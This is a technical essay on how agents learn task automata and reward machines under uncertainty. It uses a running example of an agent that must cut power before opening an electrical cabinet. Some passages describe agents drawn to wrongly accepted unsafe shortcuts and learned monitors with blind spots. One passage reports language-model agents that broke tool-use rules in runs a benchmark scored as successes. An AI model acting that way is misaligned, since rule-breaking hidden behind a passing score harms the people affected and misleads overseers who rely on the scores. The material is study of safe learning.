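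Suppose two candidates remain for the cabinet: "any number of a, then b", with probability 0.7, and the true task, "one or more a, then b", with probability 0.3. Under minimum regret, ab scores 1 because it satisfies both, and b alone scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the agent cuts the power first. Maximum coverage also favours ab. Under the most-likely criterion, however, b and ab are equally good, and an agent that discounts later rewards prefers b because it is shorter. The chance-constrained criterion with $\delta=0.3$ drops the true task and gives the same result.

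One of these two candidates accepts only executions that the other also accepts. When candidates are nested like this, an agent that tries to satisfy all of them behaves as the most specific one requires. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) has a similar example with a plate, a bowl and a fork, in which the robot does best to follow the stricter of two nested specifications. The criteria differ more when no execution satisfies every candidate. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid the agent from visiting a place that a third formula, with probability 0.8, requires it to visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the two improbable formulas, and minimum regret satisfies the third.

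Neither criterion accounts for how bad a violation would be. If a jammed switch kept the agent from cutting the power, b would still have a positive score of 0.4 under minimum regret, and the agent would open the live cabinet. Deciding whether a trial is worth its risk requires a separate calculation.

Shah and colleagues also had a robot arm set a dinner table with eight objects, including two plates and a bowl that had to be placed in a fixed order. An earlier method had inferred 25 possible formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. The table shows results from 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion.

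| Criterion | Formulas kept | States | Runs that broke the true rules | Different orders used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the ordering rules, so an agent that committed to it broke the rules in half of its runs. Keeping two more formulas removed nearly all of these violations. Keeping all 25 made the agent only slightly safer, but it required far more states and restricted the robot to fewer of the 6,720 valid orders. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, although many of the formulas here overlapped. The result also depends on the probabilities, because the chance-constrained agents would have dropped the true formula and others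 with the missing rule if these had been much less probable.

### Missing teachers and missing candidates

Every teacher in the experiments with labels and preferences was a program that knew the target. A person may be absent, not know the answer, or struggle with a question like baab, which describes something nobody would do. If no answer comes, the agent has to stop, which for the user is the same as a false rejection. Roy and Huang leave tests with people and with wrong labels to future work.

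A more basic objection is that agreement means nothing if the true task is not among the candidates. Roy and Huang show how easily the true task can be left out. In some runs, their teacher hinted at the type of rule to look for, and the learner searched formulas of that type first. Correct hints saved up to 16% of the labels, but wrong hints cut the success rate from 100% to 74% without an environment and to 54% with one. The learner widened its search only when no candidate fitted the labels, and often a wrong formula fitted them. When it used the same hints only to decide which formulas to compare first, it excluded none and still found every target.

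Aineto and Scala's method can detect a missing candidate when its version space becomes empty, but this may happen too late. Suppose the cabinet is safe to open if the power is off *or* the agent wears gloves. A plain list of required facts cannot express this "or". The agent first succeeds with the power off, bare hands and the torch on, and then with the power on, gloves and the torch on. The only fact common to both successes is that the torch is on. Every candidate, even the pessimistic model, now allows the agent to open the live cabinet with bare hands as long as the torch is on. Because the candidates agree, nothing prompts the agent to ask a question. The version space becomes empty only when the agent tries to open the live cabinet with bare hands and fails.

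## What happens when the agent acts on an untried order

An agent that has learned its machine from the two successes ab and aab will eventually be able to open the cabinet before cutting the power. The record does not cover that order, but the machine still accepts or rejects it, and the agent acts on the result.

### The machines side by side

The table below lists the machines that the rules produce for the cabinet. The true task is one or more a's followed by a single b. Of the 31 traces of at most four events, 15 start with b, meaning that the agent opens the cabinet with the power on.

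| Machine | Labels used | Accepted, out of 31 | Of these, start with b | Shortest accepted trace | b | ba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | successes ab, aab | 2 | 0 | ab | rejects | rejects |
| Least k-reversible, k = 1 (true task) | successes ab, aab | 3 | 0 | ab | rejects | rejects |
| Least k-reversible, k = 0 | successes ab, aab | 4 | 1 | b | accepts | rejects |
| Tightest with two states, by count (odd run of b) | successes ab, aab | 10 | 5 | b | accepts | rejects |
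| Smallest, returns to its initial state | successes ab, aab; failure b | 11 | 5 | empty trace | rejects | rejects |
| Smallest, at least one a | successes ab, aab; failure b | 26 | 11 | a | rejects | accepts |
| Smallest, accepts everything | successes ab, aab | 31 | 15 | empty trace | accepts | accepts |

The comparison is slightly uneven because two of the smallest machines had a third label, the failure on b. With that label, Angluin's method would also have discarded k = 0. The label would not have helped a search for the tightest two-state machine, which would have returned one of the same two smallest machines.

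### The order that attracts the agent

Among the traces its machine accepts, an agent chooses the one with the highest discounted reward, which is usually the one it can finish in the fewest steps. Suppose the cabinet is ten steps away directly and sixteen by way of the switch, and the discount factor is 0.95. A reward of 1 is then worth about 0.60 by the direct route and 0.44 by the longer one. With the machine for k = 0, the agent walks straight to the cabinet and opens it live, because the only trace out of 31 that the machine misclassifies is the one the agent prefers.

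The machine for "at least one a" misclassifies 23 traces, 11 of which start with the live cabinet. Yet an agent that follows it cuts the power and stops. The machine accepts a trace as soon as it contains an a, and not before, so touching the cabinet never earns a reward. The agent achieves nothing, but it touches a live cabinet only if it takes a random action.

A wrongly accepted trace therefore does harm only if the agent expects more from it than from every correctly accepted one. Whether it does depends on the room as well as the automaton, as in the grid where every route to the office ran past the coffee machine.

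Bonuses for progress strengthen the attraction. Parac and colleagues give each machine state $u$ a potential

$$\Phi(u)=|U|-d(u),$$

where $|U|$ is the number of states and $d(u)$ is the length of the shortest path from $u$ to the accepting state. Moving from $u$ to $u'$ earns a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(u')-\Phi(u)$. In the three-state machine for k = 0, the initial state has potential 2 and the accepting state has potential 3. With $\gamma=0.9$, opening the cabinet at once earns a bonus of 0.7, while cutting the power leaves the machine where it was and costs 0.2. In the machine for the true task, cutting the power earns the 0.7. Such bonuses do not change which policy is optimal for a given machine. They only get the agent there sooner, and on the wrong machine they punish it for taking the precaution.

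*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) studies a related problem, in which agents change themselves to satisfy a classifier. Because agents move towards whatever the classifier accepts, one false positive can attract agents that would otherwise have avoided it. In the version that allows no false positives, the learner outputs the minimal concept consistent with its data.

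### Which mistakes come to light

If the machine wrongly accepts an order and the agent tries it, the harmful attempt also produces the counterexample that corrects the machine, provided the agent sees its rewards. A false rejection is not corrected this way, because the agent has no reason to try an order the machine rejects, and an untried order produces no counterexample. JIRP avoids this problem only because its agent eventually tries every attainable sequence.

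Random actions are a slow way to find a rejected order. Suppose an agent moves in one of four directions and picks the direction at random in 10% of its steps. If a particular ten-step detour contains no step the agent would have preferred, the chance that it takes that detour is $(0.1/4)^{10}$, or about one in $10^{16}$ per attempt.

Learning theorists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to eat it. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner that chooses its own cases. It picks one out of $T$ cases, predicts yes or no, and sees the true answer only if it predicted yes. Both kinds of mistake count equally. The number of mistakes that even the best learner must expect depends on the class of candidates:

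- If the candidates can label arbitrarily large sets of cases in every possible way, the number grows in proportion to $T$. An adversary can then answer at random, and the learner gets half the cases wrong.
- Otherwise the number grows at most roughly as the square root of $T$. For some classes it grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$, and for some it stays below a fixed limit.

Both extremes have counterparts among automata. Prefix trees recognise the finite languages. Whatever labels a set of traces has, some finite language matches them, so a learner that considers every finite language gains nothing from experience. Automata with a limited number of states form a finite class, so the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit. The bound on size makes learning possible, and JIRP's proof also needed this kind of bound.

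The square root comes from a trade-off between trying and refusing. Suppose 100 different orders each come up 100 times, and at most one of them is allowed. A learner that tries each order once fails up to 100 times, while one that refuses them all misses up to 100 successes. Either way, the learner can expect roughly 100 mistakes, which is the square root of the 10,000 cases.

In Devale and colleagues' general strategy, the learner keeps all the candidates that fit so far. It first sets aside those that accept few of the remaining cases, since if one of them were correct, refusing everything would miss few acceptable cases. It then tries the case that the largest share of the other candidates accept. If the attempt fails, it drops every candidate that accepted that case. Once no candidates remain, it refuses every case that is left. A reinforcement learner instead tries the order with the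 highest reward according to one machine, even if most other machines that fit the record reject it.

When an agent acts on a learned machine, it also collects a narrower range of data for learning the next one. Parac and colleagues add artificial traces to the record for this reason. Their learner lists the paths through its current machine that lead to the accepting or the rejecting state, forms all subsequences of each path, and labels the resulting traces as the machine would. These traces are meant to preserve what the machine has got right when real traces of it become rare, because a learner that allows for sensor errors may treat rare traces as noise. Learners that must fit every stored trace exactly do not need the artificial ones.

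The artificial traces can also preserve mistakes. In the machine for k = 0, the only path to the accepting state is b alone, so the machine would add b to the record as a success. In the experiments, an artificial trace has a quarter of the weight of a real one, so enough real failures on b would outweigh it. The artificial traces also don't widen the data, since they contain only orders for which the machine already has a path.

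A failure must also show up in the reward to correct the agent's automaton. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) learned a finite automaton from the runs of agents built on large language models and checked it against five rules for using tools in retail tasks. They found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. A learner that trusted those scores would record 21 forbidden traces as allowed. Similarly, if the agent is rewarded for fetching something from the cabinet whether or not someone gets a shock, opening the cabinet while it is live will look like a success.

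The situation reverses when the agent has only demonstrations. A false rejection ends as soon as a demonstrator performs the rejected order, but a false acceptance can last forever because nobody demonstrates the orders that fail. Gold's theorem formalizes this problem for learning in the limit, and approximate learning is not much easier. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) considers learners that see random examples of what is allowed and only have to be nearly right with high probability. Without assumptions about how the examples arise, such learners cannot even learn halfspaces, rules that divide a space in two with a flat boundary.

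The absence of failures is informative only if failures could have appeared. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* treats a sample with no negative examples as an easy case. There, the examples are drawn at random and labeled correctly, so if all of them are positive, almost everything is probably allowed. Demonstrations contain no failures by design, so drawing the same conclusion from them would be a serious error.

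Demonstrations also reflect the demonstrator's habits. An electrician who always cuts the power exactly once will never show that cutting it three times is harmless, so a learner that wrongly rejects the repeated cuts will keep doing so as long as it learns only from those demonstrations. Still, it makes sense for a learner to prefer mistakes that its feedback can reveal. This favours a permissive machine if the agent sees rewards and can tolerate failure, and a narrow one if it sees only demonstrations.

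### When a trial pays

Apple tasting counts a shock and a missed shortcut as one mistake each. To weigh them properly, suppose there is a chance $p$ that an untried order is allowed. If it is, the agent gains $G$ on each use compared with the best order it already knows, and it will use the new order $N$ times, including the first. If it is not, the first attempt does harm $H$ and the agent never repeats it. The expected gain from trying is $pNG-(1-p)H$, so a trial pays when

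$$pNG > (1-p)H, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{H}{NG+H}.$$

The table gives the value that $p$ must exceed when $G=1$.

| Number of uses | H = 20 | H = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

An agent that follows a single machine cannot make this calculation, because it treats $p$ as 1 for every order the machine accepts and as 0 for every order the machine rejects, whatever the stakes. The accept-everything machine and the prefix tree are therefore both poor guides to whether an order is worth trying.

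Opening the cabinet straight away saves six steps and raises the discounted reward from 0.44 to 0.60, a gain of 0.16 per use. With a harm of 20 and a hundred uses, $p$ would have to exceed 0.56. The order aaab is never worth trying deliberately, because a third pull of the switch only takes time. The prefix tree's false rejection of aaab therefore loses no reward in normal use. But if the agent has already cut the power three times by accident, the loss is large, because opening the cabinet would finish the task and the prefix tree rejects every continuation.

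The hard quantity to estimate is $p$. Of the 216 four-state machines that fit the cabinet record after four failures, 60 accept bb. If each machine were equally likely, $p$ would be 0.28, and with $G=1$, $H=20$ and a hundred uses the rule would recommend opening the live cabinet twice in a row. Anyone who knows why b failed would put $p$ close to zero. Counting machines is a poor way to estimate $p$ here because the count depends on how automata happen to encode languages and has little to do with electricity.

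The rule also leaves out what the agent learns about other orders, so it undervalues some trials. If a failure would destroy the agent, $H$ must include both the immediate damage and everything the agent would have earned from the orders it already knows. If getting a reliable answer reduces the agent's reward by $C$, asking is better than trying whenever $C<(1-p)H$. With $p=0.5$ and $H=20$, the agent should give up as much as 10 in reward for an answer, provided the order is worth at least that much to it.

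Unreliable sensors make even a familiar order risky. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells in the grid have coffee. False alarms are common enough that when the sensor detects coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 0.65. If the signal for "power cut" were equally unreliable, an agent with a correct machine would still often open a live cabinet. More uses would not help, because the harm could recur each time.

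### Events without a transition

A learned machine may have no transition for some event in some state because that event never occurred there in the record. The designer must decide what the machine does in that case, and this choice can matter more than the number of states.

The machines of Parac and colleagues stay in their current state if no transition matches. This is sensible when most events have nothing to do with the task, but it changes which traces a prefix tree accepts. If the tree for ab and aab loops instead of rejecting, it ignores b at the start, a third a, and everything after a success. It then accepts every trace in which some b comes after some a, which is 16 of the 31 instead of 2. The machine for the true task, with loops in place of its rejecting state, accepts exactly the same 16. The treatment of missing transitions makes the two machines accept the same traces,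 even though they have different numbers of states and come from different rules.

The looping tree still rejects b alone, so it gives the agent no incentive to go straight to the cabinet. But it accepts bab, in which the agent opens the live cabinet, cuts the power and opens the cabinet again. Nothing in the machine discourages opening the cabinet while it is live, so an agent that passed it on the way to the switch would have no reason to leave it closed.

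Sending missing transitions to a sink means that any unrecorded step makes the task impossible to complete, even a harmless one such as walking across the room. The faster variant of JIRP gives the sink a fixed but arbitrary reward. If that reward were positive, the machine would assign a reward to every unrecorded step, and a design that looks cautious would encourage the agent to experiment.

Huang and colleagues send every missing transition to a default state that loops on every event. Their automaton is a monitor, and each of its states has an estimated risk that the run will fail. The default state has a single risk score, so the monitor gives the same warning for every untried order, whether the agent has opened a live cabinet or pulled a switch once too often. The monitor never leaves that state, so later events in the run cannot change the score.

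*HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) compiles written instructions for language-model agents into state machines. Every state that does not end the run must have a default transition, which the machine follows if no other condition holds. If an operation fails or its output is unreadable, the machine moves to a fallback state and the run ends. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) instead hands control to something more capable when the screen doesn't match the stored machine.

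WorldBuilder013 and Li also use the instructions to check the machine. If the text requires one operation before another, their compiler removes the states that perform the earlier operation and tests whether the machine can still reach the later one. If it can, the compiler rejects the draft. For the cabinet, one written rule, "cut the power before you open it", would exclude the machine for $k = 0$ without any failed attempt. This only works if someone knows the rule and writes it down, but that is easier than choosing $k$ or a size limit.

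### Machines that recognise forbidden traces

So far, the machines have accepted the traces that the task allows. A safety monitor may instead recognise forbidden traces and permit everything else. The most specific machine then becomes the most permissive one. With no recorded failures, a prefix tree of failures forbids nothing. Given a single recorded failure, b, it forbids only b and permits the other 30 of the 31 traces, including bb, ba and bab.

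Angluin's guarantee likewise applies to forbidden traces when the learner generalises from failures. If the language of forbidden traces is k-reversible for the chosen $k$, the learner never forbids an order that the task allows, but it may permit forbidden ones until it has seen enough failures. For example, if b and bb have both failed and k = 1, the learner forbids any unbroken run of b but still permits ba.

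This change does not affect which orders the smallest-machine rule permits. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of a deterministic automaton gives a machine with the same number of states that accepts exactly the traces the original rejected. The smallest machines for the forbidden traces are therefore the smallest machines for the allowed ones with those states swapped.

Choosing the most specific machine is safe only if the machine describes what the agent may do. If it describes what the agent must not do, a designer who wants a cautious monitor has to choose the largest forbidden language that fits the record, from a class that rules out forbidding everything except the recorded successes.

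### Conservative concepts

The same difficulty arises outside automata. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, list "conservative concepts" among eight research problems. In their example, a system must make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it learns the simplest concept that separates the two groups, it may produce extremely tiny screwdrivers, which fit the concept and are cheaper to make. If it learns the narrowest concept, it may be unable to make any, because only the 10,000 originals qualify and it cannot copy them exactly. Taylor and colleagues want a concept between these extremes that still excludes highly unusual cases.

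The Alignment Forum page *conservative concept* illustrates the choice with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept. "All odd numbers" is simple but includes −1 and $9^{999}$. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrow but not simple. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is fairly simple and fairly narrow, and "primes between 3 and 19" is narrower still but somewhat more complex. How much more complex depends on whether the learner already knows what a prime is, just as the size of a subgoal automaton depends on the notation.

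The page's main argument for conservatism is that nobody can think of every failure in advance. A system that makes burritos might see one poisoned with botulinum toxin, labelled as bad, and learn to avoid that toxin but not ricin. If the system learns a narrow concept, the good examples help rule out ricin too, because none of them contains any poison. In the cabinet example, both successes begin with cutting the power, so a narrow enough learner could keep that feature without ever seeing a failure.

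"Simple, and accepting as little as possible" is close to searching for the tightest machine within a size limit. With three states and the lowest count, that search led to the same machine as k = 0. An agent that follows that machine and wants its reward quickly picks b alone, for much the same reason that a cost-conscious manufacturer would pick the tiny screwdriver. *conservative concept* raises the general worry that even a narrow concept may include a few dangerous instances, and that strong optimisation may find them.

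Taylor and colleagues go through several existing methods and find a difficulty in each:

- Training a classifier and producing whatever it accepts most confidently leads to adversarial examples, which are odd inputs that the classifier gets wrong. People may struggle to label such inputs, and correcting many of them still leaves others.
- Inferring a reward function from behaviour tends to produce a simple boundary too, so maximising that reward leads back to the edge cases.
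- A system could try to make objects that a critic cannot tell from the originals. But telling objects apart may be much easier than making them, for example if the system lacks the exact shade of paint.
- Comparing only the important features of the examples could help, but the program that extracts those features may have adversarial examples of its own.

Taylor and colleagues also suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. Under this definition, the agent acts only where all candidates agree. Unless something else has already excluded the prefix tree, this brings back the paralysis they wanted to avoid. They leave open what a reasonable conservative concept is, and whether the idea picks out a single natural kind.

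The forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* replaces the boundary with a limit on how far a system may depart from its examples. The system first learns a probability distribution $b$ over the examples, then produces new instances from another distribution $f$. The "bits of unnaturalness" of $f$ are

$$u=\max_x \log_2\frac{f(x)}{b(x)}.$$

No instance is then more than $2^u$ times as likely under $f$ as under $b$, so if the cost is never negative, the expected cost under $f$ is at most $2^u$ times the expected cost under $b$. Suppose demonstrators choose ab 60% of the time. An agent that always chooses ab has $u\approx 0.74$ bits, and its expected cost is at most 1.67 times theirs. If demonstrators open the cabinet first once in a thousand times, an agent that always does so has $u\approx 10$ bits, and the bound on its expected cost is about 1,000 times theirs.

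This limit addresses the attraction directly, because it keeps the agent from concentrating on one rare order, however high the reward. But it does not distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. According to the post, every new way of making burritos produces burritos that were unlikely before, so the system might end up unable to act. Many small departures can also add up when the agent acts repeatedly.

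A less rigid response is to flag unfamiliar steps. According to *conservative concept*, a system could prefer plans made of familiar steps and, if an unfamiliar step looks much better, show that step to the user before taking it. The agent at the cabinet would then ask about b instead of trying it or ruling it out.

Christiano (2016), in a comment on the burrito problem, thought it critical to separate two cases. In one, people hope that a system generalises a concept as they intended. In the other, a process that people can actually run defines the concept, and the system only has to avoid mistakes about its verdict. For a task automaton, a reliable teacher is such a process, and so is a reward that reflects the whole task. An agent that has only demonstrations has no such process, so it depends on its rule for generalising.

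## Learning speed and the cost of generalising little

How much a narrow machine slows learning depends on how much freedom the task leaves. Suppose an agent must complete five subtasks, each exactly once and in any order, and the episode then ends. There are 120 possible orders. The prefix tree has one state for each distinct beginning of an order, which makes 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326 states, not counting the rejecting state. A machine that remembers only which subtasks are done has one state for each set of finished subtasks, or 32 states.

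A learner that accepts only what it has seen must see all 120 orders. If demonstrators choose among them uniformly at random, this takes on average

$$120\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{120}\right)\approx 644$$

demonstrations, and the last missing order alone accounts for 120 of these. After 100 demonstrations, the next order is still new with probability $(119/120)^{100}\approx 0.43$, so the prefix tree would reject almost half of the correct runs it meets. The numbers grow quickly with each further subtask.

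| Subtasks | Orders | States in the prefix tree | Sets of finished subtasks | Random demonstrations to see every order | Chance that the next order is new after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 15 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 65 | 16 | 91 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 120 | 326 | 32 | 644 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 720 | 1,957 | 64 | 5,153 | 0.87 |

Angluin's algorithm with $k=0$ needs fewer demonstrations. Number the subtasks 1 to 5. If 12354 and 21354 both succeeded, the learner can infer from 21345 that 12345 also succeeds. But, as with the three parcels, it never infers a step that no demonstration contains, such as doing subtask 3 when exactly 1 and 2 are done. There are 30 ways to take the third step, and each demonstration shows one of them. Seeing all 30 takes about 120 random demonstrations on average, so the learner needs at least that many.

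The smallest machine may be too small to be useful here. If the environment makes it impossible to repeat a subtask, a reward machine that counts completed subtasks up to five predicts every reward correctly with at most six states. An agent that can't see which subtasks are done would then know that three are finished, but not which two remain. The same problem arises in Wu and colleagues' building with the locked room.

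### More states, more values to learn

Extra states can also slow down the agent after it has its machine, because it keeps a separate value function for each state. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, 32 machine states require 12,800 values and 326 states require 130,400. If the agent updates only the value function of the state it is in, each state also gets less experience. When four subtasks are done, the small machine is in one of 5 states and the prefix tree is in one of 120. An agent that does the subtasks in random order therefore visits each of these tree states 24 times less often than it would each of the small machine's 5, and has to learn the way to the last subtask separately in each.

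Sharing updates between machine states can remove this disadvantage. Suppose the tree contains all 120 orders, all value functions start out equal, and each physical step updates every machine state. The tree's states for 12 and 21 give the same rewards for every continuation, so their value functions receive the same updates and stay equal. The agent then needs exactly as many steps in the environment as it would with 32 states, but about ten times as much computation.

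This argument fails while the tree is incomplete. After 100 random demonstrations, the tree contains about 68 of the 120 orders on average. The state for 12 may lack a branch that the state for 21 has, and the agent then undervalues a good continuation. The tree also changes with every new order, so a learner that resets its value functions after each change, as JIRP does in its basic form, would have to relearn them each time.

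Theoretical bounds on regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with an optimal policy, show both possibilities. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) considers probabilistic reward machines, in which an event may lead to several states. Its bound for one algorithm has the leading terms

$$D\sqrt{OAT\,(O+\log(T/\delta))}\;+\;D\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_q E_q\,T\,(Q+\log(T/\delta))},$$

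where $O$ is the number of observations, $A$ the number of actions, $T$ the number of steps, $Q$ the number of machine states and $E_q$ the number of events possible in state $q$. The bound holds except with a small probability proportional to $\delta$, and $D$ measures how long the agent may need to get from one combined state to another. Extra machine states enlarge only the second term. If $D$ stays the same, replacing the 32-state machine with the full prefix tree makes that term roughly five times larger over a million steps.

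*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) gives a regret bound whose leading term grows with $\sqrt{HOAT}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode. The number of machine states does not appear as a factor in the bound. This fits the argument about shared updates, since what an agent learns about moving around a room holds in every machine state.

### Exact fit to noisy rewards

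Even choosing the smallest machine generalises too little if the machine must reproduce noisy rewards exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fetches equipment, digs up gold or platinum and takes it to a market, where the payment varies with the ore's purity and the market price.

A transition in an ordinary reward machine always outputs the same number. If noise makes 100 successful episodes end with 100 slightly different rewards, a machine that fits them needs at least 100 different transitions. With five events, each state has only five transitions, so the machine needs at least 20 states, and at least 200 after 1,000 such episodes.

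If the same event sequence occurs twice with different rewards, no ordinary reward machine can fit the data. In the task with five subtasks, there is a better than even chance that two of the first 14 random demonstrations follow the same order. JIRP's convergence proof also no longer holds when rewards conflict, because it requires the true machine to fit every stored trace.

Corazza and colleagues replace exact fit with a tolerance. Each transition of their *stochastic reward machine* outputs a probability distribution, and a trace counts as consistent if every reward $r_i$ in it satisfies

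$$|r_i-\mu_i|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean reward that the machine predicts for that step. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is half the width of the widest range of rewards that any transition can produce, and the learner has to know it in advance. When a counterexample appears, the learner first tries to adjust the predicted means without changing the machine's structure. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits within the tolerance. It then re-estimates the means from all the traces it has collected.

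They compared this method with JIRP on the mining task and on a farming task in which the agent plants, waters, harvests and sells, with ten runs each. JIRP timed out on both as it tried to infer larger and larger machines, while the new method learned to earn the optimal reward. Without noise, the two methods did equally well. A third method averaged the rewards over repeated runs of the same trace before inferring a machine. It learned more slowly on the mining task and got stuck on the farming task, where the same trace rarely occurs twice.

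A tolerance has its own risk, because one very noisy reward can hide a difference elsewhere in the task. Suppose opening the cabinet safely gives a reward of 1, opening it live gives 0, and an unrelated reward varies over a range of width 1. The tolerance is then 0.5, and a machine that predicts 0.5 for every opening of the cabinet fits both outcomes. The smallest machine again need not track whether the power is off. Corazza and colleagues' proof that the method converges to an optimal policy excludes such cases by assuming that no interval of width $2\epsilon$ covers two reward distributions with different means.

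### Safe action models

Caution slows learning much less if the agent can see the facts on which its next step depends. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) studies an agent that must never carry out a failing plan, for example because it cannot replan afterwards. The agent has only records of successful plans, with a full description of the situation before and after each action. From these it learns the pessimistic model that Aineto and Scala later paired with an optimistic one. In this model, an action's preconditions are all the facts that always held before it, and its effects are only the observed changes.

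In the task with five subtasks, if the agent can see which subtasks are done, the two demonstrations 12345 and 54321 are enough for the most cautious learner of this kind to permit all 120 orders. Before subtask 3, the first demonstrator had done only 1 and 2, and the second only 4 and 5. The two situations share only the fact that subtask 3 was not done, so that is the only precondition the learner keeps. The same happens for every other subtask, because any two subtasks occur in opposite orders in the two demonstrations.

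With random demonstrations, the learner has to see each of the ten pairs of subtasks in both orders. After ten demonstrations, the chance that it has missed an order for any pair is below 2%. The prefix tree needs 644 demonstrations on average because it cannot compare situations across different histories.

Stern and Juba prove that, under their assumptions, plans made with this model always succeed in reality. The learner may overlook an effect without making a plan fail. Suppose that opening a drawer switches on a light, but the light was already on whenever a demonstrator opened the drawer. The learner doesn't record the light as an effect, but it keeps "the light is on" as a precondition. It therefore plans to open the drawer only when the light is already on, and its prediction is then correct.

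The price is that the agent sometimes finds no plan although one exists. Let $\epsilon$ now be the acceptable probability of this happening on a solvable problem, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability that the demonstrations are too unrepresentative to achieve it. Stern and Juba show that it is enough to observe

$$m\ge\frac{2\ln d\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X|+\log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

plans, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|X|$ the number of variables that describe a situation, and $d$ the largest number of values a variable can have. For five subtasks, with $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 1,753 demonstrations. That is far more than the task needs, because the bound covers the worst case. For ten subtasks, it gives 5,169, although there are 3,628,800 orders. The requirement thus grows roughly in line with the size of the model, while the number of orders explodes.

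The number of actions can itself become large if every combination of objects counts as a separate action. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, avoid this by learning about types of objects. When a truck drives from A to B, the learner also finds out something about driving from B to C. The bound becomes

$$m\ge\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(2N\ln 3+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

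where $N$ counts the ways in which the possible facts can apply to the objects that each action involves. It doesn't depend on how many trucks or places there are. For a small delivery problem with $N=6$, 324 demonstrations are enough for $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$.

In practice the learner needed far fewer. Juba and colleagues tested it on twelve domains from a planning competition, and it found the true model after one demonstration in eleven of them and after two in the other. Each demonstration contains many actions, and for each action the learner sees which relevant facts held at the time. An older method without a safety guarantee needed at least as many observed actions in every domain. For robots painting a floor of 5 by 4 tiles, it needed 52 instead of 16. The researchers stopped each run when the learned model matched the true one. An agent in actual use doesn't have the true model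 to compare against, so it wouldn't know that it had finished learning.

Juba and colleagues also show that the pessimistic model is the least restrictive one that the record proves safe. Even so, a plan may exist when the planner finds none. If 90% of all problems are solvable and the planner fails to solve 5% of those, a plan exists in about 31% of the cases in which it finds none.

### Visible facts and hidden states

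These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent must see every relevant fact, each action must have a fixed effect, and each precondition must be a list of facts that all have to hold. The demonstrations must also come from the same mix of problems that the agent will face later.

Juba and colleagues explain how to relax some of these assumptions. A learner could treat every statement of the form "this fact or that fact" as a possible precondition. In the earlier example, where either cutting the power or wearing gloves made the cabinet safe, it would then keep "power off or gloves on", because this held in both successes. Longer statements of this kind require considerably more demonstrations. If the sensors make random errors at known rates, Juba and colleagues expect that the learner could still be safe with high probability. They also believe it could cope with mild gaps in what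 the agent sees. But if the environment itself is random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they think no learner can guarantee safety.

Even with these relaxations, the method is not one for learning automata. It compares the situations in which an action worked, which requires seeing those situations, but the states of a task automaton are hidden. The learner sees only events and must decide whether two histories lead to the same state. If it treats every history as leading to a separate state, it gets the prefix tree and has nothing to compare. Assuming that some histories lead to the same state is already generalising, and the safety proof does not cover that assumption.

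Stern and Juba contrast their result with predicting the output of an unknown finite-state machine, which researchers believe to be computationally intractable in general. Their agent also knows its goal, whereas an agent with a task automaton has to learn what counts as success.

*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) partly addresses hidden states. Its method tracks exactly which action models fit when the agent sees only some facts at each step, and in several common cases it does so in polynomial time. The number of traces it needs is also polynomial in the number of features. However, the features that describe a situation are fixed in advance, while an automaton learner has to work out for itself what to remember. A designer can make cautious learning efficient again by adding a sensor or a memory bit for "the power is off", but has to know that the power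 matters.

### Merging by the last event

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, show how well a very simple merging rule can work on real records. They took runs of software agents, most of them built on language models, from twelve public datasets, including coding, web browsing and customer service. They reduced each message to one of between 6 and 42 activities, such as a call to a particular tool. Their method then has three steps:

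1. It builds the prefix tree of the recorded runs.
2. It merges all states that the same activity leads to, so that the machine remembers only what happened last.
3. It removes a transition that occurred only once, unless this is the only way out of its state.

The result has one state for each activity plus an initial state. Every state accepts, so the machine rejects a run only when it has no transition for the next activity. The machine as it stands before the third step is also the most specific of its class. When every state accepts, any two beginnings share the empty continuation, so Angluin's algorithm with $k=1$ would merge exactly the same states.

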